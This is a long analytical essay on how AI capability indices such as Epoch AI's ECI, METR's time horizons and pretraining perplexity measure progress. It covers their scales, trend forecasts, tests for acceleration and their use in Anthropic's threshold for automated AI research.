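*The Price of Intelligence* therefore also multiplies each model's price by the number of tokens the model produced on a fixed set of tasks. The results do not show that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48. These versions cover different periods, and all their intervals include zero.

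The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and the study applies them to every earlier month. As a result, 66% of the observations rely on a later measurement. If a provider changed a model's settings in 2025 and halved its token use, the change would not appear in these data.

The results also do not contradict Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They track the cost frontier, meaning the cheapest way to reach each level across models, effort settings and token budgets. The per-task data in *The Price of Intelligence* cover only 14 of the 87 models on that frontier. Settling the question would require monthly token counts taken under recorded test conditions.

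## What a unit of the index means

A price index that adjusts for capability multiplies the gap between two models by a price, so a ten-point gap should mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is true of an interval scale such as Celsius, where the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as the step from 60°C to 70°C. Ratios need a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. Zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. An ordinal scale, such as the finishing order of a race, gives the ranking but not the size of the gaps.

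The ECI's zero is also a convention, but its unit is disputed. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, while Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such an index can show which of two models is better but not how much better.

### The case for a linear scale

In its FAQ, Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that a steeper trend in the ECI means faster progress, but that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to it.

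Under the index's equation, a point of capability has a constant meaning within any one benchmark. Each extra point adds a fixed amount, the benchmark's slope, to the logit of the expected score. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 8, whether the model starts at 130 or 150.

A ten-point gain on the index does not mean the same thing on every benchmark. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it multiplies the odds of success by 2.2, and on benchmarks with steeper slopes it multiplies them by more. In the Elo system used for chess, by contrast, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one against any opponent. An index would share this property if all its benchmarks had the same slope, as the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, assumes, but the slopes of real benchmarks differ too much.

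Epoch AI published individual models' scores from an early version of the ECI. These scores show what a step of roughly ten points looked like at three places on the scale.

| From | To | Test | Score before | Score after | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (100.6) | LLaMA-65B (111.7) | GSM8K | 21% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning (140.2) | OTIS Mock AIME | 7% | 71% | 3.5 |
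| o3-mini, high (140.5) | GPT-5, medium (150.0) | FrontierMath | 11% | 25% | 1.0 |

We can't tell from the scores whether these three steps are equally impressive, because no benchmark measures how impressive a gain is. Lewis makes the same point about the Rasch model. Even if every benchmark had the same slope, the result would be an interval scale of how well models answer test questions, and their performance may rise unevenly with the ability the questions are meant to measure.

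### Where the spacing comes from

Lewis starts from the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capabilities. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. The step from 50% to 88% counts for twice as much as the step from 27% to 50%. If the curve were a straight line, it would count for 1.65 times as much. This part of the argument is algebra, and it is correct.

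Lewis also says that other curves fit the scores about as well as the S-curve. Ho and colleagues' test of a clipped straight line supports this. The line had a smaller average error, but the S-curve did slightly better on AIC and BIC, two standard scores for comparing statistical models.

Better data could settle the matter, because tests of different difficulty should agree about the spacing of the same models. Suppose three models take an easier and a harder test:

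| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Harder test | 12% | 27% | 50% |

In logits, Model 2 is halfway between the other two models on both tests. On a straight line, it is still halfway on the easier test, but on the harder test the second gap (23 points) is about one and a half times the first (15 points). Scores like these would favour the S-curve over the straight line, but the two differ here by only a few percentage points. A typical score misses its prediction by about 10 points, so it would take many models to tell which fits better.

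Lewis concedes that the choice of curve changes fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring versions of Gemini, much more than the broad picture. One reason is that most models have middling scores on at least some tests, and the curves nearly agree there, differing mainly near the floor and the ceiling. On the S-curve, the step from 65% to 80% is 1.24 times as large as the step from 50% to 65%, while on a straight line the two are equal.

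To illustrate the concession, Lewis replaces each model's ECI with its rank. The two have a correlation of about 0.97, and their charts look alike. This is weak support for the distances, because it mainly shows that models are spread fairly evenly along the scale. Rank would be a poor measure of progress, since a developer that released one big improvement as ten small upgrades would climb ten places instead of one. The spacing also depends on the anchors as well as the curve. *The Price of Intelligence* found that removing six anchors changed the distances between models but left their order almost unchanged.

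### How much the data can fix

If each benchmark's score may rise with capability along a curve of any shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Stretching one part of the capability scale and squeezing another leaves every predicted score the same, as long as each benchmark's curve is redrawn to match. Mokken scaling, a statistical method for this situation, can use almost any data because it assumes only that better models score higher, but it produces no unit.

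The ECI also assumes that all its benchmarks have the same S-shaped curve, which the fit may only shift or stretch. If that were exactly true, and the tests overlapped well, the data would leave much less freedom to warp the scale, because an arbitrary warp would give easy and hard tests curves of different shapes. But Lewis doubts that real benchmarks share one shape. For example, a benchmark with half easy and half hard questions has a curve with two steps.

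Even a perfect fit would leave one large choice open. The equation predicts scores from the difference between capability C and difficulty D. We could define a new quantity H = exp(C) for each model and h = exp(D) for each benchmark, and write the same prediction in terms of their ratio:

σ(α × (C − D)) = H^α / (H^α + h^α)

The left side and the right side give identical scores for every model on every test, so no benchmark result can support one over the other. Equally spaced models at 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale would be at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the other, where the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Describing the ECI as linear therefore depends on a choice to add capabilities instead of multiplying them, which is made for convenience.

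### Tests built around current models

Designers want new benchmarks to separate the best models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. Lewis worries that the index mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. If progress slowed but each new benchmark separated models more sharply than the last, scores might still climb at the same pace.

The fit estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, but the estimate can be wrong when the link models are weak. If a new test's true slope is 2 and the fit puts it at 1.5, a gain of 2 logits on that test counts as 1.33 units instead of 1, so the index overstates progress by a third.

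Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. The ratio rises to about 2 without the penalty on large values that the ECI's original fitting method used. The estimated slopes therefore depend partly on this penalty, at the point in the record where new tests replace old ones.

The subjects of the tests have also changed. Many newer benchmarks involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of recent models. "General capability" may therefore mean something slightly different at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Lewis thinks this could explain part of the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The warning is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the distortion is.

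### The same problem in schools

Education researchers face much the same problem when they measure how much pupils learn each year. They put tests for different school years on one scale, which they call vertical scaling. A nine-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so tests for neighbouring years share some questions, and researchers use these to link all the tests in a chain.

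The link between two school years measures growth in units of the spread of pupils' results. Suppose the average Year 5 pupil is 1 standard deviation ahead of the average Year 4 pupil, using the spread in Year 4, and the average Year 6 pupil is 0.8 standard deviations ahead of the average Year 5 pupil, using the spread in Year 5. If both years are equally spread out, learning has slowed from 1 to 0.8. But if Year 5 is 1.4 times as spread out as Year 4, the second gain is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 Year 4 standard deviations, and learning has sped up.

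Whether the spread widens depends on how the method stretches one test's scale to fit the next. In a capability index, the slopes determine this stretching. Lewis describes vertical scaling as notoriously hard for this reason. Some methods compress the upper part of the scale and others expand it, and we have little independent evidence for choosing between them.

The index builder has less data than the schools do. A large exam may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils, while Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI, with many scores missing. But AI models don't get tired, and testers can reset a model and run it again. If someone pays for the runs, testers can do much better linking experiments than schools could ever arrange.

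### Time horizons

One way out is to look for a unit that already means something outside the tests. METR's time horizon uses human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the index's equation with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the difficulty is measured by timing people instead of estimated in the fit.

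The odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has odds of four to one on a one-hour task, or 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the same model's 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their index predicts these horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Eighteen single benchmarks had enough data for the same exercise, and their median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. The fitted relation is:

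time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.19 units in C doubles the horizon. On the ECI's scale, that is about 4.5 points, close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI reported when it launched the ECI.

The relation also explains how the same models can produce both a straight line and an exponential. The table applies the relation to three models from the paper, so its horizons are predictions rather than METR's measurements.

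| Model | Capability | Gain | Predicted horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 0.56 | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 0.49 | 181 minutes | 151 minutes |

The second step is slightly smaller than the first on the index but almost six times as large in minutes, even though both columns contain the same information.

Lewis shows the same thing with METR's raw results. The share of tasks that a model completes rises by about 6 percentage points for each doubling of its horizon. We should expect this if the tasks are spread evenly across doublings of length, because about 17 doublings separate a one-second task from a 29-hour one, and 100 points divided by 17 is roughly 6. A steady rise in the number of tasks completed then appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

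### Whether an hour is a fair unit

Hours have a true zero, and most people have some idea of what a two-hour task involves. But treating hours literally as amounts of capability gives odd results. Lewis cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, it was a step of 1.3, or roughly 6 ECI points. The problem is less extreme at 80% reliability but remains, since the upgrade was still about 40% as large as everything before it. Estimates at this end of the scale are very uncertain.

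Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people as well as from AI, because the time someone needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this pattern. If so, equal gains in ability would produce equal numbers of doublings in task time.

The length of a task also depends on whom the tester times. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired when both did tasks drawn from METR's code. If the same factor applied to all tasks, timing only its engineers would cut every horizon to a tenth but leave the number of doublings between two models unchanged, so doublings are a safer unit than hours.

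The assumed curve matters here too. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 failed some of the short ones. According to Lewis, changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated 50% horizon by about 25%, even though the model would have done better. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so without them the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

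Hours could still be a sensible unit, because employers pay for work by the hour and a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of programmers first found a 20% slowdown with AI tools and later a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats.

Lewis considers money the least bad summary, since what buyers will pay for an upgrade at least shows what it is worth to them. But willingness to pay is different from capability, and it also depends on competition, habits and how well people have learned to use the models.

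### The ceiling on time horizons

Time horizons can also saturate, the problem they were supposed to fix, because the suite runs out of long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR described the model as "at the upper end of what [METR] can measure without new tasks". *My picture of the present in AI* also calls METR's old benchmark mostly saturated for measuring 50% horizons.

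Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and a model completes 60% of them. Its 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, but the data don't show by how much. The curve reaches 50% at 24 hours if β = 1 and at 36 hours if β = 0.5. The 80% horizon is shorter and may still lie within the suite's range, so it can remain useful for a while after the 50% horizon has become an extrapolation.

The straight line from the index to the horizon doesn't remove this ceiling. The formula gives a horizon of weeks for a high enough capability, but no one has measured a horizon that long.

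The real remedy is to add longer tasks. These are easier to join to the old ones than two ordinary benchmarks are to each other, because the time a human needs is a common measure of difficulty for a 4-hour task and a 40-hour task. The tester should still run some models on both sets, because the people timed on the new tasks may be faster or slower than those timed on the old ones. If older models did not attempt the new tasks, their horizons are based on the earlier suite, and the record should mark the change as a new vintage.

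### Prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that needs no test questions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in this kind of prediction drives much of the progress in AI, and proposes it as a measure that developers could share. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and published the company's own figures. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for an unnamed model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token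 rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits a week later, with safeguards before each step up.

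Log-perplexity has a fixed unit that doesn't depend on the S-curve, but equal falls in loss aren't necessarily equal gains in capability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, and a fall of 0.05 may be harder to achieve, and mean more, when loss is already low than when it is high. Lewis compares log-perplexity to human reaction time, which scientists can measure exactly but which is only loosely related to intelligence.

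The levels are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

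Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning (the later stage that trains a model on tasks such as coding), companies can shift the figure by changing how they train or evaluate, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The summary also compares loss with Anthropic's AECI.

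| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. Among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but it is 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, with AECI values of 130, 133 and 140. Time horizons mostly rank models in the same order as the index, with different spacing. Rescaling loss cannot reproduce the index because loss ranks models in a different order. Loss measures a model before the later training that now accounts for much of what users see.

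A separate estimate shows how much progress might not show up in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore only halve the speed of progress, although Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The 52% is a ratio of two speeds on the ECI, so it also depends on how the ECI spaces its scores. Kaplan instead suggests tracking several measures together, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

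### Which claims survive a change of scale

The dispute over units does not affect a claim about an index if the claim stays true under every order-preserving change of scale. The invented record below shows the best model's score each January, on an index and on a second scale whose values double with every five index points.

| Year | Index | Doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 10 |
| 2 | 142 | 53 |
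| 3 | 150 | 160 |

Progress slowed on the index, which rose by 12 points and then by 8, but more than doubled its pace on the doubling scale, which rose by 43 and then by 107. If a rival developer reaches 142 in July of Year 2, it is six months behind the leader on both scales, because both put its model level with the one the leader had six months earlier.

| Claim | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Model Q is better than model P | Yes |
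| Developer B overtook developer A in July | Yes |
| Open-weight models reach the leader's level six months later | Yes |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Yes |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4 to GPT-4o | No |
| The average model gained 5 points this year | No |
| Progress was twice as fast as last year | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |

One of the two claims about steps holds on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, because GPT-4o lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 contains the smaller step. The other claim compares two steps that don't overlap, so rescaling the index could change which one is larger.

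Acceleration is a partial exception. If the frontier curves upwards on the index, it also curves upwards on the doubling scale, since that scale exaggerates gains near the top. But the frontier can curve upwards in hours without doing so on the index, so acceleration in hours is weaker evidence than acceleration in index points. A scale that compressed gains near the top could still remove the acceleration seen on both.

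The ranking of models is also uncertain, whatever scale the index uses. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, so the benchmarks broadly agree on which models are better but often disagree on the order of similar models. Benchmarks in the same field agreed no better than those in different fields (median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79), which gives some support for a single ranking.

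Researchers can often restate a gap in capability as a gap in time. *Frontier Lag*, for instance, measured in ECI points how far the models tested in academic evaluations trail the best available ones. The same comparison could instead give the number of months since the best available model was only as capable as the one tested. That number would be the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, including the ECI and hours of human work.

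## Forecasting from the index and detecting a change of pace

The simplest forecast from a capability index extends its past trend in a straight line. This is reliable only if the pace stays the same, so forecasters also test whether it has changed. Both the forecast and the test depend on the index's scale, because a steady rise on one scale can be an acceleration on another.

### Fitting a line to the record-setters

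A line through every model would partly reflect how many small, cheap models developers released. Forecasters therefore usually keep only the models that set a record on the index when they came out. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.3 in October. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 in November, so it doesn't count. Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, set the next record at 153.1. Forecasters then fit a straight line to these records by least squares, and its slope is the pace of the frontier.

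This rule selects scores that are slightly too high, because a model is more likely to set a record if the index happens to overrate it. It also gives more weight to frequent releases, since a developer that splits one upgrade into five adds five data points to the fit instead of one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by also fitting daily values that rise steadily from one record to the next, and its main conclusions stay the same.

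### The forecast of late 2025

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One of their units is about 24 ECI points, so this is about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). They extended the trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, or 192 on the ECI scale. They called the forecast naive because slower growth in computing power could reduce the pace and AI that speeds up AI research could increase it.

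The paper also converts its forecast into time horizons, using the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes for a capability of C, but some of its figures don't match the formula. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. The main text says about 5 months, and a footnote says 4. For October 2028, the paper gives a horizon of 17 weeks, but the forecast capability of 4.4 works out to about 115,000 minutes, or 1,920 hours. That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks around the clock.

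The forecast in index points is better to test than the horizon, because an error of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. The horizon would also be hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

### How the forecast has fared

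GPT-5 was almost exactly on the forecast line in August 2025. The table starts from GPT-5's ECI of 150 and adds 13.1 points a year.

| Model | Released | Forecast | Actual ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.7 | 153.1 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 | +1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 164.5 | 169 | about +4.5 |
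| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 | +7.5 |

Every record-setting model up to June 2026 scored within two and a half points of the forecast, but the last two models in the table scored well above it. Fable 5.2 is about seven months ahead of the forecast. Even growth of 0.67 units a year, the top of the paper's interval, would give only 170 for November.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope, but individual models also scatter around the line. Epoch AI publishes a prediction interval that includes both. Its line, fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. For mid-November 2026 the line gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score "just one data point", and about one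 model in twenty should land above such an interval even if the trend hasn't changed.

Part of the gap may also come from the index itself. The last two values in the table are from November, after Epoch AI had switched to the Bayesian fit introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its November value. It is unclear whether the new method or new benchmark scores caused that rise. If Fable 5.2's value is inflated by the same amount, its lead over the forecast shrinks to 4.5 points.

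*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) shows that the results also depend on the number that replaces a score of 100%. On ARC-AGI's fitted curve, a score entered as 99.9% implies an ECI of 178, and one entered as 99% implies 167. A model's scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but the newest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

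Forecasting the index is also different from forecasting how well models will do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### A backtest from September 2024

A backtest makes a forecast from an earlier date and compares it with what happened. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately picked the worst possible date, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In their data, every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

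The forecast error depends heavily on where the series starts. In Epoch AI's values from September 2026, five models set records between March 2023 and June 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through their scores rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

The data begin in 2023, so a mechanical rule would count LLaMA-65B, released that February with an ECI of 110, as the first record. It wasn't one, because GPT-3.5 had come out in 2022 and was better, and Epoch AI starts its own trend at GPT-4. With LLaMA-65B included, the line rises by 9.3 points a year and reaches 140 in August 2025. Adding this one weak model changes the forecast by nine points.

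Both lines are too low, by more than "slightly". The values come from a refit two years later, so this does not fully test what a forecaster could have known.

### A test for acceleration

To detect a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the record-setting models, one before a break and one after it, with the break at whichever date gives the best fit. The test detects a change if the second slope is large enough relative to the first (twice as steep, in their main example).

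They tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. They created models whose capability rose steadily and then accelerated, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They then generated scores from these, fitted the index to the scores, and ran the test. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference, and the test detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

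The test also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Letting the break date vary contributes to this, because a few models in a row that score high by chance can look like a new trend.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has recently doubled. Out of 100 such situations, the pace has doubled in 10. Even if the test catches all 10, it also raises a false alarm in 38% of the other 90, which is about 34. Only 10 of the 44 alarms are real, so after an alarm the observer should put the chance of a doubling at 23%. That chance would be 44% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% with the highest.

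An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using it. Rerunning the test on the same models a month later adds little, because the two results share most of their data, and it creates another opportunity for a false alarm. The absence of an alarm can be more informative. If the noise is moderate and the test almost always detects a doubling within three months, three months without an alarm make a doubling very unlikely.

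### The bend of 2024

Several analyses have found that progress sped up in 2024.

| Analysis | Before | After | Ratio | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI data to September 2026 | 6 points a year (non-reasoning) | 14 points a year (reasoning) | 2.2 | September 2024 (set in advance) |
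| Epoch AI, METR time horizons | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

The first three rows are not independent, because they all use Epoch AI's benchmark data. The speed-up in the first row is just below the twofold threshold, so Ho and colleagues' own test would not have detected it.

For the second row, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and found 17 record-setting models. Two joined lines fitted these records better than a single line, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines fitted better in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the penalty. But the size of the speed-up is uncertain because there are so few records, and its 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

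The interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, three weeks before the first reasoning models came out. Those models could still have caused the break, because the method requires the lines before and after it to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models, and the two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A jump in September 2024 would therefore make the estimated date of the break several months too early.

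In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI allowed for a jump and compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. It repeatedly fitted each type to the early data and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months.

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish what kind of acceleration occurred, which matters a great deal for long forecasts. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

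### Better models or steeper tests

The change in 2024 could also be partly an artefact of the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. As Lewis argues, these benchmarks suit reasoning models and have steeper slopes than older tests, and the fit may underestimate those slopes.

By a rough calculation, this could explain a good part of the acceleration but not all of it. Lewis put the new slopes at about 1.5 times the old ones, or twice the old ones without the penalty in the ECI's older fitting method. If the higher figure is right, the older method overstated recent progress relative to earlier progress by a factor of 2/1.5 = 1.33, and the speed-up of 1.85 would shrink to about 1.4.

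METR's suite also joins different kinds of task, so its series may not independently confirm the bend that Epoch AI found in October 2024. Very short software actions make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and most of the rest are longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would appear to speed up once models got past the short ones. However, the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, GPT-4 already had an average score of 36% in March 2023, which put it past the easiest quarter a year and a half before the bend.

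The results for mathematics and WeirdML don't settle whether steeper tests caused the acceleration. The mathematics index, which joins an older test, MATH Level 5, to newer and steeper ones, shows an acceleration that WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, does not. We would expect this if the steeper tests were the cause, but Epoch AI offers another explanation based on how models are trained. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. Mathematics answers are easy to check automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

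| Explanation | ECI and mathematics index | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Models improved faster at everything | Bend | Bend |
| Models improved faster at skills that developers trained | Bend | No bend |
| New tests are steeper | Bend | No bend |

The results are evidence against the first explanation but don't distinguish between the other two. The evidence against the first is weak because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a modest change of pace.

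Comparing developers gives a better clue. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 bend comes from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's show no such bend until late 2025. This matches the ECI data, in which Anthropic's top score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 21 points a year from then until June 2026.

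If steeper tests were the whole explanation, both companies' trends should have bent at the same time, but Anthropic's bent later. The idea that the new tests suit reasoning models fits this delay a little better, because Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out only in February 2025. But that was still well before Anthropic's lasting change of pace. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning came later at Anthropic. Each company has released few models, so this evidence is only suggestive. Together with the timing of METR's bend, it makes a real speed-up in the trained skills the most likely explanation, though the tests may have exaggerated its size.

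The best way to separate the explanations would be to give models from both periods the same test, with a band wide enough to cover them all. Because the questions would stay the same, a bend couldn't come from newer, steeper tests. WeirdML comes close, since its fitted curve gives expected scores of 18% for GPT-4 and 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its main weakness is the lack of early scores, which testers could fix by running more models from 2023 and early 2024, many of which have open weights.

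They should then repeat all the runs with tools and more attempts, though this second set would include fewer old models because some of them can't use tools at all. A bend under the original rules would favour a general speed-up, while a bend that appeared only in the second set would suggest that models had improved mainly at the skills developers trained. If neither set showed a bend, steeper tests would become the leading explanation for the acceleration in the ECI.

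## Using the index to judge dangerous capabilities

People use a capability index as a warning in two ways. A developer may watch how fast the index rises for signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Others may use a model's score on the index to judge a particular dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers. The two uses need different evidence and go wrong for different reasons.

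### A threshold for the pace of AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. In practice, "dramatically" means that the pace doubles, so two years of progress happen in one.

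Anthropic watches for a doubling with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, describes the method. Anthropic fits Ho and colleagues' equation to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the external ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with public ECI values.

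Anthropic then applies a version of Ho and colleagues' two-line test to the models that set records on the AECI, each at its best setting. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, so a ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

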